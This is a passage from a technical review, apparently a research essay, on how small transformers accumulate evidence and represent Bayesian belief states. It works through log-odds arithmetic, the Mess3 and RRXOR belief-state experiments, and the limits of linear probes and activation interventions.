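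A network could also infer the latent variable and still predict poorly from it. When the new inputs in the regression tasks had three times their usual spread, both networks did much worse. When Mittal and colleagues replaced the learned prediction stage with the true formula, most of this decline disappeared, except in the nonlinear regression tasks, where the latent variable was hard to infer.

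The additive readout does not prevent a transformer from outputting a mixture. The rotation experiment shows this most clearly, because adding the hypotheses' weighted log-probabilities would give a completely different answer there. But a memorised bonus, a formula applied to counts and an explicit posterior over hypotheses can all produce the same probabilities, and therefore the same training loss. Telling them apart requires finding the posterior in the network's activations and changing it.

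## How evidence is added up into a posterior

To weight hypotheses by their posterior probabilities, a network must first combine the evidence from all the tokens so far. Addition suits this step because Bayes' rule becomes a sum in logarithms. But attention averages over tokens instead of summing. It also processes all earlier tokens at once, while some problems call for updating the posterior one token at a time.

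### Bayes' rule in logarithms

Taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule for a context x₁, …, x_t gives

log P(z | x₁ … x_t) = log π(z) + Σ log P(xᵢ | z, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) − log P(x₁ … x_t)

where the sum runs over the tokens, and its terms are called log-likelihoods. Since the last term is the same for every hypothesis, a predictor can keep one total for each, the log-prior plus the log-likelihoods. A softmax over these totals is the posterior.

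If the tokens are independent under each hypothesis, as with rolls of a die, each token's log-likelihood depends only on that token. The order of the tokens then makes no difference, and a network can compute the log-likelihoods separately at each position before adding them.

With two hypotheses, only the difference between the totals matters. This difference is the log-odds, and each observation adds its log-likelihood ratio to it. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.8 under hypothesis A and 0.4 under B, and both are equally probable at the start. Each head adds ln 2 = 0.69 to the log-odds of A, and each tail subtracts ln 3 = 1.10. Three heads and a tail bring the log-odds to 0.98, so A has a posterior probability of 0.727.

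Every Bayesian predictor computes its posterior by multiplying probabilities across observations, which is different from multiplying them across hypotheses. In a table of log-probabilities with a row for each hypothesis and a column for each observation, we get the posterior by adding along each row. A product over hypotheses instead adds the log-probabilities for the next token down a column. In the coin example, the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.691 on the next flip, and the weighted geometric product gives it 0.710. Both use the same posterior, computed by adding logarithms. Finding that a transformer adds log-probabilities is therefore evidence against a mixture only if we know that it adds them across hypotheses.

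### What attention can supply

In the simplest scheme, the vector that attention takes from each position holds the token's log-likelihood under every hypothesis. A head that attends equally to all n positions outputs the average of these vectors, which is their total divided by n. For the four coin flips, the average log-odds is 0.245, which would give A a probability of 0.561 instead of 0.727. To recover the total, the network has to multiply the average by the number of observations, which it must get from somewhere other than the average itself. It also has to add the log-prior only once, rather than for every token.

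The softmax inside attention normalises over positions, not hypotheses, so it doesn't turn the summed evidence into a posterior. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) gives a construction in which attention only fetches the beliefs to combine, and the MLP adds their log-odds and converts the sum back into a probability. For example, if two independent pieces of evidence would each raise a belief from 0.5 to 0.9, together they raise it to 0.988.

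The attention softmax can produce a posterior if the hypotheses are about positions, such as which earlier token is relevant to the current one. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) shows that this requires each attention score to equal the log-prior of a position plus the log-likelihood of the query, up to a constant that all positions share. Ordinary attention scores satisfy this if the queries follow a Gaussian distribution around the key of the relevant position, with variance √d, where d is the dimension of a key vector. The keys must also have equal norms and the positions equal priors, or the prior must favour keys with larger norms by exactly enough to cancel the key-norm term in the Gaussian log-likelihood. The head's output is then the posterior mean of the value vectors.

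Chedid warns that attention weights resemble posterior weights but are not necessarily the same thing. Any set of positive weights that sum to one can be called a probability distribution, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that the Gaussian assumptions hold. Even where they do, the posterior is over which token to use, rather than over hypotheses about what generated the whole sequence, as in a Bayesian mixture.

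In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) study sequences in which a hidden variable determines which past token influences the next one. The network has to estimate the probabilities of this variable from the context. They construct a three-layer transformer that performs one step of mirror descent. This optimisation method, in its usual form for probabilities, adds a correction to each log-probability and renormalises. They prove that this single step is a first-order approximation of the Bayes-optimal predictor. Transformers they trained from scratch closely matched the construction in their predictions and attention patterns, and deeper ones performed about as well as several steps of mirror descent.

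### Likelihood ratios from labelled examples

When the network chooses between two labels, it must output their log-odds, so each component can add its share of the evidence directly to the logits.

In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) trained small two-layer transformers on tasks of this kind. Each prompt contains 32 labelled points in 16 dimensions and one unlabelled point x. In the first task, the two classes are Gaussian clouds centred at k + μ and k − μ, where k and μ change with every prompt. The log-likelihood ratio is 2μ·(x − k), which is linear in x. In the second task, the classes have the same centre but different variances, so the ratio depends on the squared length of x.

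| | Transformer's accuracy | Accuracy with the true parameters | Linear correlation with the true log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different means | 78.3% | 84.6% | 0.86 |
| Different variances | 83.0% | 84.0% | 0.60 |

In the variance task, the network's logits rank points almost exactly as the true ratio does (rank correlation 0.98), but they are a nonlinear function of that ratio. The network therefore separates the classes well but gets the size of the log-odds wrong.

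Limited data may explain most of the 6-point gap in the first task, which Chaudhry and Gadkari attribute to approximate inference. The comparison predictor knows μ and k, while the transformer has to estimate them from 32 noisy points. A classifier that estimated the means by averaging the points in each class would be right only about 79% of the time, and its score would have a correlation of about 0.88 with the true ratio. The transformer comes close to both figures. In the variance task, each class's points provide about 256 numbers for estimating a single variance, so limited data lowers accuracy much less.

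Prompts with shifts k three times as large as in training give better evidence that the transformer learned an approximation that works over the training range, not the general formula. Averaging the points would work equally well on these prompts, but the transformer's accuracy fell to 64.7% and the correlation to 0.57.

Removing the position information made almost no difference in the first task (78.2%), which is expected if the network adds up evidence without regard to order. The two tasks also seem to use different circuits. In the first, some first-layer attention heads write strongly along the direction that separates the two answers, with cosine similarities above 0.7, which Chaudhry and Gadkari compare to voting. In the variance task, the first-layer heads hardly write along this direction, and the intermediate activations barely correlate with the log-likelihood ratio until the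 final output. This makes sense if the network first has to compute squared lengths. However, the evidence for different circuits consists of correlations and alignments, and the study did not intervene on the circuits.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the network averages over possible values of μ and k or uses a single best estimate of each. Chaudhry and Gadkari suggest testing this with hypotheses whose parameters remain uncertain after the context.

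### A hidden common cause

In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) traced how a complete network adds up evidence and then intervened on the result. Their data consist of groups of three tokens. One represents a *parent* variable, which is plus or minus with equal probability. The other two represent its *children*, which each independently take the parent's value with probability p. The three tokens appear in random order, followed by a delimiter. When one or both children come before the parent, the network has to infer the parent from them.

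This process has three versions, called contexts, with p equal to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Each context has its own six tokens, one for each value of three two-valued variables. Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 transformers, each with two layers, one attention head per layer, a residual stream of 16 dimensions and 4,051 parameters. For each model they chose one context in which it was never trained to predict the parent from both children. In those cases they removed the parent from the loss and prevented later positions from attending to the parent. If the model still combined two children correctly in this context, it must have transferred the method from the other two contexts.

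The exact log-odds that a parent is plus are ±λ after one child, ±2λ after two children that agree, and zero after two that disagree, where λ = ln(p / (1 − p)). For p = 0.9, λ is 2.20, and the parent's probability of being plus is 0.90 after one plus child and 0.988 after two.

The trained networks predicted well in the training cases. On the withheld cases, their KL divergence from the exact answer was about ten times as high, but still far below that of a random baseline. The networks also learned that once the parent is visible, the first child provides no further information about the second. However, Mohammadpour and Franke kept the checkpoint of each model that was closest to the exact Bayesian probabilities on validation data, so the sample is biased towards networks that look Bayesian.

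Each token's embedding has one part that identifies the variable and another that identifies its value. The plus tokens of all variables share a direction, and the minus tokens point the opposite way. A variable's two value tokens are farther apart in contexts with a higher p, so the embedding also reflects how strong the evidence is.

Each model has only one useful attention head, which is in the first layer in 31 models and in the second in the other 14. Its attention pattern depends on position and not on which tokens are present. To see how the head combines two tokens, Mohammadpour and Franke fitted the residual stream after it as a sum of one contribution per token. The fit left almost nothing unexplained. Each token's contribution was between 0.54 and 0.57 times as large as when that token appeared alone. This ratio would be 1 if the network added the tokens and 0.5 if it averaged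 them, so the network roughly averages them.

This leads to the counting problem described above, because the average of two plus children is the same as one plus child. The direction in the residual stream that carries the evidence, which Mohammadpour and Franke call the *belief coordinate*, therefore has only three values (plus, minus and zero), while the exact log-odds have five.

Bayes' rule requires the log-odds to double when two children agree, and the final LayerNorm supplies most of the missing increase. The parts of the embeddings that identify the three variables add up to zero once we subtract their mean, so the average of any two is minus half the third. If they are equally long, the identity part of the residual stream is half as long after two children as after one, while the value part stays the same length when the children agree. LayerNorm divides the whole vector by its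 overall scale, so a shorter identity part means a smaller divisor and a larger contribution from the value part to the logits. If the identity part made up the entire scale, the log-odds would exactly double. Other parts of the vector do not shrink in this way, so LayerNorm's effect falls short of doubling, and other components make up some of the shortfall.

The divisor in the additive readout can therefore carry information about the amount of evidence. This mechanism transferred only partly to the withheld cases. The log-odds were right after one child but fell short of 2λ after two, because the divisor shrank only 67% as much as in the training contexts. Mohammadpour and Franke attribute the shortfall to many small misalignments between components, none of which explains it alone.

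The same mechanism might not be able to count observations in long contexts. The network can compute the count from which variables are missing because this task has at most two children and each variable appears exactly once, but a stream of a hundred die rolls lacks that structure.

### Testing whether the sibling levels off

Predicting the parent needs only the sum of the evidence, because the parent's two values are tokens and their log-odds are the posterior. Predicting the second child, or *sibling*, from the first requires an average over the two possible values of the parent:

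P(Y) = p · P(X) + (1 − p) · (1 − P(X))

P(X) is the probability that the parent is plus, and P(Y) is the probability that the sibling is plus. Rearranging gives

2P(Y) − 1 = (2p − 1)(2P(X) − 1)

Mohammadpour and Franke write the same relation in log-odds, using the identity 2P − 1 = tanh(Λ/2), where Λ is the log-odds of P. Chedid states the general property behind it. If the individual predictions stay fixed, a mixture's probability changes in proportion to the posterior weight, but its log-odds do not.

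This difference is large when p = 0.9. Doubling the parent's log-odds from 2.20 to 4.39 only raises its probability from 0.90 to 0.988, so the sibling's prediction has little room to change. The table shows the sibling's log-odds under three rules, with the probability in brackets. The linear rule gives the same log-odds as the mixture at the first point, and these double when the parent's log-odds double.

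| Rule for predicting the sibling | Parent's log-odds 2.20 | Parent's log-odds 4.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 1.52 (0.820) | 2.09 (0.890) |
| Weighted geometric product | 1.76 (0.853) | 2.14 (0.895) |
| Linear readout | 1.52 (0.820) | 3.03 (0.954) |

Even if we knew that the parent was plus, the sibling would be plus with a probability of only 0.9. The mixture and the geometric product therefore both level off at log-odds of 2.20, while the linear readout goes past this limit. Levelling off would rule out the linear readout, but it wouldn't show that the network averages probabilities. The mixture and the geometric product are easier to tell apart when the belief about the parent is weaker. If the parent has a 0.75 probability of being plus, the mixture gives the sibling a probability of 0.70 and the geometric product gives it 0.75.

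In the intervention, Mohammadpour and Franke added different amounts of belief to the residual stream just after the useful attention head, and measured the effects on the parent and the sibling. One unit is the amount a single child normally contributes. After one child, adding a unit changed the parent's log-odds by slightly less than λ. After two children, the same addition had a larger effect, and the increase closely matched the gain they had measured in LayerNorm, which supports their account of how the network counts evidence.

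The sibling's probability followed the mixture relation across the range of added beliefs, with the smallest error at p = 0.9. If a sequence already contains one plus child, adding a plus unit corresponds roughly to the doubling in the table, where a sibling that follows the mixture relation has to level off. The three rules also differ most at p = 0.9. At p = 0.7, doubling the parent's log-odds takes the sibling's probability to 0.638 under the mixture and 0.656 under the linear rule, so a good fit there would do little to distinguish these two rules.

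In Mohammadpour and Franke's equation for the mechanism, the parent's and the sibling's log-odds are both proportional to the belief coordinate. This causes no conflict at the three values that occur naturally (minus one, zero and plus one), because a straight line through zero can match the mixture at all three. For larger beliefs, the equation becomes the linear rule and contradicts the mixture relation, under which the log-odds level off. The intervention results support the mixture relation, but neither the main analysis nor the appendices examine this levelling off separately or compare the fit with that of a linear or geometric rule.

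LayerNorm alone cannot explain the levelling off, because it divides the parent's and the sibling's logits by the same number and so leaves the ratio between their log-odds nearly unchanged. In the mixture, this ratio falls from 0.69 to 0.48 as the parent's log-odds double. Some nonlinear component after the attention head, most likely an MLP, must therefore make the sibling's log-odds level off. Mohammadpour and Franke do not trace this step.

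The intervention is good causal evidence that an internal belief controls two predictions together, roughly as Bayes' rule requires. It is weaker evidence that the network averages probabilities instead of log-probabilities. The parent is also an unusually easy hypothesis to represent, since it often appears as a token and the network is trained directly to predict it. As a next step, Mohammadpour and Franke suggest studying causes that are never visible.

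### Hidden states that change

The parent keeps its value while the evidence accumulates, but the state in a hidden Markov model can change at every step, so an old token is evidence about an old state. The forward algorithm handles this by computing each belief from the previous one. A single attention layer cannot run this recursion over a long context, because each head combines vectors from all earlier positions at once, and none of these vectors contains the result of a previous update in the same layer.

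Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, propose that attention computes the following approximation:

r(t) = π + Σ [P(state at t | token at i) − π]

Here π is the long-run distribution of the hidden state, and the sum runs over all positions i up to t. Each term is the change that the token at position i alone would make to the probabilities of the current state. The terms do not depend on each other, so attention can compute them in parallel.

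Piotrowski and colleagues tested this on the Mess3 process, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Each state emits its favoured token with probability α, and at every step the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x. With α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, we can compare the approximation with exact Bayesian updating when the same token keeps appearing. These are the probabilities of the state that favours that token.

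| Number of identical tokens | Approximation | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| 3 | 0.827 | 0.788 |
| Long run | 0.926 | 0.818 |

The approximation adds probabilities, not log-probabilities, so it is not a parallel computation of Bayes' rule in log form. It assigns too high a probability to a state because it adds each token's full effect, even when earlier tokens have already made that state likely. With more informative tokens, the sum can exceed one. For example, at α = 0.9, two identical tokens would bring it to 1.21.

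The formula predicts that a token's influence is multiplied by 1 − 3x with every step into the past, so for x = 0.15 it falls to 55%, then 30%, then 17%. It also predicts that the vectors the head takes from different positions are parallel whenever the tokens are the same, and that the three tokens produce three directions that form a triangle. Both patterns appeared in transformers with a single layer and a 64-dimensional residual stream. The activations after attention also formed the fractal pattern that the approximation predicts, which differs from the pattern of exact posteriors. The MLP then corrected the approximate evidence that attention had collected, so the activations after it closely matched the exact pattern.

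When x is greater than one third, 1 − 3x is negative. At x = 0.5 the process never stays in the same state, so evidence for a state at one step is evidence against it at the next. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head's influence cannot alternate in sign. Piotrowski and colleagues found that networks with one head performed worse in these cases. Networks with two heads whose vectors pointed in opposite directions predicted well and showed the expected alternating pattern.

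These successful predictions are strong evidence for the formula in this process because they cover the attention weights, the vectors and the number of heads. But the match is best for α between 0.2 and 0.6 and gets gradually worse outside that range, and the embeddings at the first two positions had the opposite sign from the prediction. Piotrowski and colleagues do not fully explain how the MLP makes its correction. They also compared activations with theory but did not change the beliefs to test their effect.

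The formula does not extend easily to other processes. *Constrained belief updates and geometric structures* describes a test from a 2025 hackathon using the RRXOR process, which repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The formula predicts that earlier tokens contribute nothing through attention. Yet a four-layer transformer reached 89% of the optimal performance, and attention in its last layer decayed with distance, somewhat as in Mess3. The hackathon team regards these results as preliminary. The formula fails here because the third bit depends on a combination of two tokens, and adding up what each token implies on its own cannot capture that.

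### Narrowing the hypotheses over several layers

When there are many hypotheses, a network may not have room for a separate total for each one. Several layers can then help, because one layer's results can determine which evidence the next layer collects. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) studies when this is useful.

The task is linear regression, y = θ·x plus noise, where the hidden vector θ changes with each prompt. The network pools information from the examples through a limited number of channels, each carrying one number. A one-layer network makes all its measurements of θ at once, while a deeper network with the same total number of channels can base later measurements on the results of earlier ones.

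Whether this flexibility helps depends on the prior. If θ comes from a Gaussian distribution, the remaining uncertainty depends on which measurements the network makes, but not on their results. Earlier results therefore don't change which measurements are best, and a single layer can make all of them. In the experiments, one-layer and multi-layer networks indeed had about the same error.

Raj and Reddy also built a prior in which depth should help. Each possible θ corresponds to one of 256 paths through a binary tree with eight levels. The sign of one coordinate at the top shows which branch to take, and another coordinate on that branch determines the next turn. A deep network can follow the path by measuring one relevant coordinate per layer. A one-layer network has to take its measurements before the relevant branches have been identified, so it has to combine coordinates from many branches,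 which weakens the signal relative to the noise. At the noise level they used, Raj and Reddy estimate from theory that following the path can resolve about 5.6 levels, compared with 2.8 for a fixed set of measurements that combines all the branches at each level.

The trained deep networks did better than the best fixed strategy Raj and Reddy could find, but worse than their simple path-following strategy. To test the mechanism, Raj and Reddy took the keys the network computed for one path and inserted them while it processed examples from another. The error rose sharply when the paths separated near the top of the tree and the replacement began in an early layer, but hardly changed when the paths were similar or the replacement began late. We would expect this if the early layers work out the first turns and the later layers use them to determine what to measure. This process would resemble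 the layer-by-layer elimination that Agarwal and colleagues described in the bijection task.

Most of these experiments used simplified attention without a softmax, although Raj and Reddy found that depth helped conventional transformers too. The results show that a network can narrow down the hypotheses without storing a probability for each. They don't show how it combines the remaining hypotheses' predictions, because the networks were trained to minimise squared error, which can't distinguish a mixture from a weighted geometric product here or in Panwar and colleagues' regression task.

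## How the residual stream holds a belief state

When the hidden cause of a sequence can change at every token, prediction depends on the posterior over its current state, called the *belief state*. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) found that a linear map could recover the belief state from a small transformer's activations, accurately enough to reproduce the fractal that the belief states form. Much of the later work on beliefs in transformers, including Piotrowski and colleagues' study of attention, builds on this result. It is good evidence that the activations encode the belief state linearly, but weaker evidence about how the network uses it.

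### One update in numbers

For a hidden Markov model, the forward algorithm revises the belief after every token. Shai and colleagues write each revision in matrix form as

η′ = η T⁽ʷ⁾ / (η T⁽ʷ⁾ **1**)

Here η is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities, and w is the new token. The entry of the matrix T⁽ʷ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i moves to state j and emits w. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, sums the entries, so the denominator is the probability of w.

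Their main example is Mess3, the three-state process from the previous section, but with states that last longer and tokens that identify them more reliably. At each step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's favoured token with probability 0.85 and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075. We call the states A, B and C, after their favoured tokens.

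If all three states are equally probable at first and the first token is A, the belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next token is B, the belief updates again.

1. The process may have moved, so the probability of state A falls to 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.7725. The other two rise to 0.1138 each.
2. Each state is weighted by its probability of emitting B, which gives 0.0579 for A, 0.0967 for B and 0.0085 for C.
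3. These add up to 0.1632, the probability of seeing B at this point. Dividing by it gives the new belief, (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

If the tokens had come in the opposite order, the first two probabilities would be swapped. Counting tokens is therefore not enough, although it was enough for rolls of a die.

The prediction for the next token averages over the states, and in Mess3 this average has a simple form. If b is the probability of the state that favours a token, the probability of that token is

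p = 0.11375 + 0.65875 b

After A and then B, the three tokens have probabilities of 0.348, 0.504 and 0.148. This distribution is a mixture in which the hidden states are the hypotheses.

### Why the beliefs form a fractal

Three probabilities that sum to one correspond to a point in a triangle, called the *probability simplex* for three states. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probabilities.

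In Mess3, each token shrinks the whole triangle of beliefs into a smaller triangle inside it. Token A's triangle has corners at (0.990, 0.005, 0.005), (0.374, 0.593, 0.033) and (0.374, 0.033, 0.593), so after an A the probability of state A is at least 0.374, whatever the belief was before. Tokens B and C shrink the triangle towards their own corners in the same way. After one token, the belief lies in one of three smaller triangles, which overlap slightly. After two tokens it lies in one of nine triangles inside those, and after three in one of 27. The pattern is a fractal because this arrangement repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

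Mathematicians call a set of maps applied in random order like this an iterated function system. In *Divergent Predictive States*, Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021) use this connection to study how much memory optimal prediction needs. They credit David Blackwell with showing in the 1950s that optimally predicting even a simple hidden Markov process can require an infinite set of beliefs. Mess3 has only three hidden states, but predicting it perfectly requires distinguishing infinitely many beliefs.

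The pattern depends on the process's transition and emission probabilities. If the process is equally likely to move to any state, only the latest token matters, so there are three possible beliefs, one for each token. If every state emits the three tokens equally often, the belief never leaves the centre. Shai and colleagues took Mess3 from *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2017). For two versions with less informative tokens, that paper estimates fractal dimensions of about 1.8 and 1.9, compared with 2 for a filled triangle.

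A finite network can't represent infinitely fine differences between beliefs. But Marzen and Crutchfield show that nearby beliefs imply similar futures, so a predictor that merges them loses little accuracy.

Some differences between beliefs don't affect predictions. Jurgens and Crutchfield give an example with two hidden states whose beliefs form a Cantor set, the fractal left after repeatedly removing the middle third of each line segment. The process produces fair coin flips, so all these beliefs make the same prediction for the entire future. A transformer trained on the coin flips would not predict them any better by representing the Cantor set. In Mess3, by contrast, any two different beliefs give different probabilities for the next token.

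### The Mess3 experiment

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers, one attention head per layer, a 64-dimensional residual stream and a context window of ten tokens. They used a million batches of 64 newly generated sequences and gave the network only the tokens, not the states or the beliefs.

They then ran the network on every possible sequence and recorded the residual stream at each position. With three tokens, there are 88,572 contexts of up to ten tokens. For each context they also calculated the exact belief, and they used ordinary linear regression to find the map

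b ≈ W a + c

where a is the 64-dimensional activation and b is the belief. W and c are the same for all contexts.

This map reproduced the fractal when applied to the residual stream after the last layer. The mean squared error was 0.0004 before the final LayerNorm and 0.0003 after it. Individual earlier layers also represented the Mess3 beliefs well.

Regression can find accidental patterns in 64 dimensions, so Shai and colleagues ran several checks. They fitted the map to 20% of the data, and its error was similar on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the contexts, the regression placed every activation near the centre of the triangle, which shows that the method does not produce a fractal from just any data. They also repeated the analysis at several points in training. The fractal appeared gradually, and the map's error fell as the network's predictions improved.

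These checks don't show whether the map recovers anything beyond the network's output. A commenter on Shai's LessWrong post *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), which preceded the paper, pointed out that the Mess3 belief is a linear function of the next-token probabilities. The formula above gives b = (p − 0.11375) / 0.65875. Plotting a perfect predictor's output probabilities would therefore show the same fractal, shrunk towards the centre.

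### Beliefs that make the same next prediction

To separate the belief from the next-token prediction, Shai and colleagues used RRXOR, a process in which every third bit is 1 if the two random bits before it differ and 0 if they match. Suppose an observer knows that the last token was the first random bit. Whether that bit was 0 or 1, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the two possible beliefs give the same next-token prediction. They give different predictions for the token after that, because if the second bit is 1, the third must be 1 when the first was 0, and 0 when the first was 1.

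RRXOR has five hidden states and 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same next-token prediction. A linear map recovered these beliefs too, and it kept apart those that give the same prediction. Shai and colleagues found that the distances between pairs of decoded beliefs matched the distances between the exact beliefs well (R² = 0.95), but not the distances between the exact next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). In Mess3, both sets of distances matched well, as expected.

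The network therefore holds information about later tokens, although its loss at each position depends only on the next token. Training can encourage this because later positions attend to earlier ones, so information stored at one position can lower the loss at later positions. A recurrent network would have to keep this information to predict optimally, because it can access past tokens only through its current state. A transformer can recompute the belief from the earlier tokens, so the theory makes stored beliefs plausible but doesn't require them.

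The map for RRXOR, however, failed on every individual layer, including the last. It worked only when Shai and colleagues joined the activations of all layers into one long vector. Their explanation is that the last layer only has to produce the next-token prediction, so it can drop distinctions that don't affect that prediction, while earlier layers can each hold part of the belief when it is needed.

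This explanation is reasonable, but the joined vector is weaker evidence than a single layer. Each attention head or MLP receives only the running sum at its own depth, so none could read the belief from several layers side by side, as the regression does. Joining four layers also gives the regression 256 inputs instead of 64. RRXOR allows fewer than 1,300 contexts of up to ten tokens, so overfitting is a bigger concern than in Mess3. The shuffling and cross-validation checks above were for Mess3.

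Still, the linear form of the beliefs is a finding about training, since the task doesn't require it. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Rick Goldstein set its weights by hand.

### How far the belief is from the logits

For any hidden Markov model, the next-token probabilities are linear in the belief. The logits must equal the logarithms of these probabilities up to a shared constant, and the logarithm is not linear. If the residual stream held only the belief, the linear unembedding could not produce the exact logits.

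We can calculate this gap for Mess3. The log-probability of a token is ln(0.11375 + 0.65875 b), which rises from −2.17 at b = 0 to −0.26 at b = 1 and is 6.8 times as steep at b = 0 as at b = 1. A straight line between these two points is too low by up to 0.44 nats, near b = 0.35.

If the logits are a linear function of the belief and are correct whenever the state is certain, they equal the average of the states' log-probabilities, weighted by the belief. A transformer that wrote the belief into its last layer and used only the unembedding to compute the logits would therefore take a weighted geometric product of the states' predictions instead of averaging them.

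The table compares the probabilities of tokens A, B and C under the two rules.

| Belief in states A, B and C | Mixture | Linear readout of the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of A | 0.773, 0.114, 0.114 | 0.773, 0.114, 0.114 |
| After one A (0.85, 0.075, 0.075) | 0.674, 0.163, 0.163 | 0.688, 0.156, 0.156 |
| After A, then B (0.355, 0.593, 0.052) | 0.348, 0.504, 0.148 | 0.319, 0.503, 0.179 |
| Evenly split between A and B | 0.443, 0.443, 0.114 | 0.420, 0.420, 0.161 |

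The linear readout adds little to the loss. Some of the 0.44-nat error cancels in the softmax, because only differences between logits matter. At the centre of the triangle, all three logits are wrong by the same amount, so the prediction is exactly right. The readout adds the most loss, 0.009 nats, when the belief is split evenly between two states. Averaged over contexts of three tokens, it adds about 0.001 nats. By comparison, seeing a single token lowers the best possible loss from 1.10 to 0.86 nats.

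Once a Mess3 transformer represents the belief state, very little nonlinear computation remains, and doing it lowers the training loss only slightly. Mess3 is therefore good for finding belief states, but it is poorly suited to telling mixtures from products, because an experimenter would have to measure the output to within about a thousandth of a nat. The rotation task in Dalal and colleagues' experiments separates the two rules far more clearly.

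The same arithmetic also weakens the evidence from the fractal in the last layer. For contexts of three tokens, weighted by how often they occur, a linear map from the exact next-token log-probabilities to the beliefs would explain about 99% of the variation in the beliefs, with a mean squared error of about 0.0012 per state. A transformer with accurate logits will therefore show a slightly bent version of the fractal in its last layer whether or not it represents beliefs separately. Shai and colleagues measured a lower error, so the residual stream probably contains more information than the logits. The results for the earlier Mess3 layers and for RRXOR are better evidence of a separate representation, because the logits do not explain them as easily.

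### Whether the fractal is surprising

John Wentworth first objected that the fractal in the LessWrong post was largely an artefact of how Shai had plotted the data. He withdrew the objection after Shai replied that a linear projection of the activations produces the fractal directly. In *Why Would Belief-States Have A Fractal Structure* (2024), Wentworth and David Lorell then explained where the fractal comes from and noted that the network's copy of it is noisy.

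The fractal comes from Bayes' rule and the process that generates the data, not from anything particular to transformers, so any system that tracks the hidden state correctly will have beliefs with this shape. One commenter objected that the result is unsurprising because a good predictor has to model the posterior anyway. Others replied that this doesn't determine how the network arranges the information, and that the linear arrangement was the new part.

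I think both sides of this exchange are partly right. The fractal adds no evidence beyond the good linear fit, but it makes the fit easy to check by eye, because an approximation that was only roughly Bayesian would blur or distort the pattern. Piotrowski and colleagues used it this way when they found a different fractal after the attention step.

A linear probe can recover beliefs from a transformer that hasn't learned to track them. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on processes with four hidden states and six tokens, then fitted linear probes to the beliefs. The probes explained between 78% and 93% of the variation, but probes on untrained transformers with random weights did about as well. With the most informative tokens, the decoded beliefs had an average KL divergence from the exact ones of 0.029 nats for the trained networks and 0.032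 for the untrained ones. With less informative tokens, the two were practically equal. A probe given only the last four tokens, with no network, matched or beat both.

A linear map can recover an approximate belief state even from the residual stream of a transformer with random weights. The belief state depends mostly on the last few tokens, and random weights still mix information about those tokens into the residual stream.

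The result does not directly apply to the Mess3 experiment, where the fit improved during training. X also stopped training once a network came within 0.02 nats of the optimal loss, which is a loose standard for Mess3 because a network could meet it while using the linear readout. But the comparison shows why a high R² means little on its own, and why an untrained network is a necessary control.

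### Whether the network uses what the probe finds

Shai told a commenter that the team had not tested whether the transformer would predict according to a belief inserted into its activations.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) compared three ways of finding the plane that holds the belief in the residual stream of the original Mess3 network. The first two were ordinary regression, as in the 2024 study, and ridge regression, which penalises large weights. The third, distributed alignment search, looks for directions that change the output as intended when edited, regardless of how well they decode the belief. For each plane, they shifted the activations towards a chosen belief and compared the network's output with the exact prediction for that belief.

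| Method | Squared error of the decoded belief | Squared error of the output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression decoded the beliefs most accurately, but edits along its plane had almost no effect on the output. Edits along the other two planes steered the output well.

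Regression weights each independent direction in the activations by its covariance with the belief divided by its variance. A direction in which the activations hardly vary can get a very large weight, even if it is only weakly related to the belief. In the Mess3 network, one direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the squared weight. It may be the direction that LayerNorm's mean subtraction leaves with no variance except rounding error. A tiny change to the activations along this direction completely changes the decoded belief but leaves the network's prediction the same.

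Testing the probe on new data does not reveal the problem, so the cross-validation in the 2024 study would not have detected it. On held-out sequences, ordinary regression still decoded the beliefs about ten times as accurately as ridge regression, but it still could not steer the output.

Emneby and colleagues thus undermine one probe, while their successful edits support the idea that some plane related to the belief controls the output. But they made those edits at the final LayerNorm, which is followed by almost nothing except the unembedding, so any plane that controls the output there must control the logits. The beliefs decoded from the two effective planes were visibly distorted, with errors of 0.003 to 0.004. A linear map from exact log-probabilities would leave a similar error, about 0.0012 per state or 0.0035 summed over the three. The effective planes may therefore hold log-probabilities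 that the network has already computed, rather than a belief it has yet to use.

X's interventions have the same limitation because they came after the second of two layers, where replacing an activation amounts to replacing the logits. With the most informative tokens, replacing an activation with one from a different inferred state changed the output by 0.236 nats, against 0.009 for one from the same state. Mohammadpour and Franke edited the belief while the network still had nonlinear computation to do, which makes their experiment on hidden common causes more informative in this respect.

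Even a faithful edit would not show that the network updates its beliefs using the formula at the start of this section. Shai and colleagues say they established a representation of beliefs but did not test for a circuit that carries out Bayesian updates. Piotrowski and colleagues' account of attention partly addresses this question for Mess3.

### From three states to many

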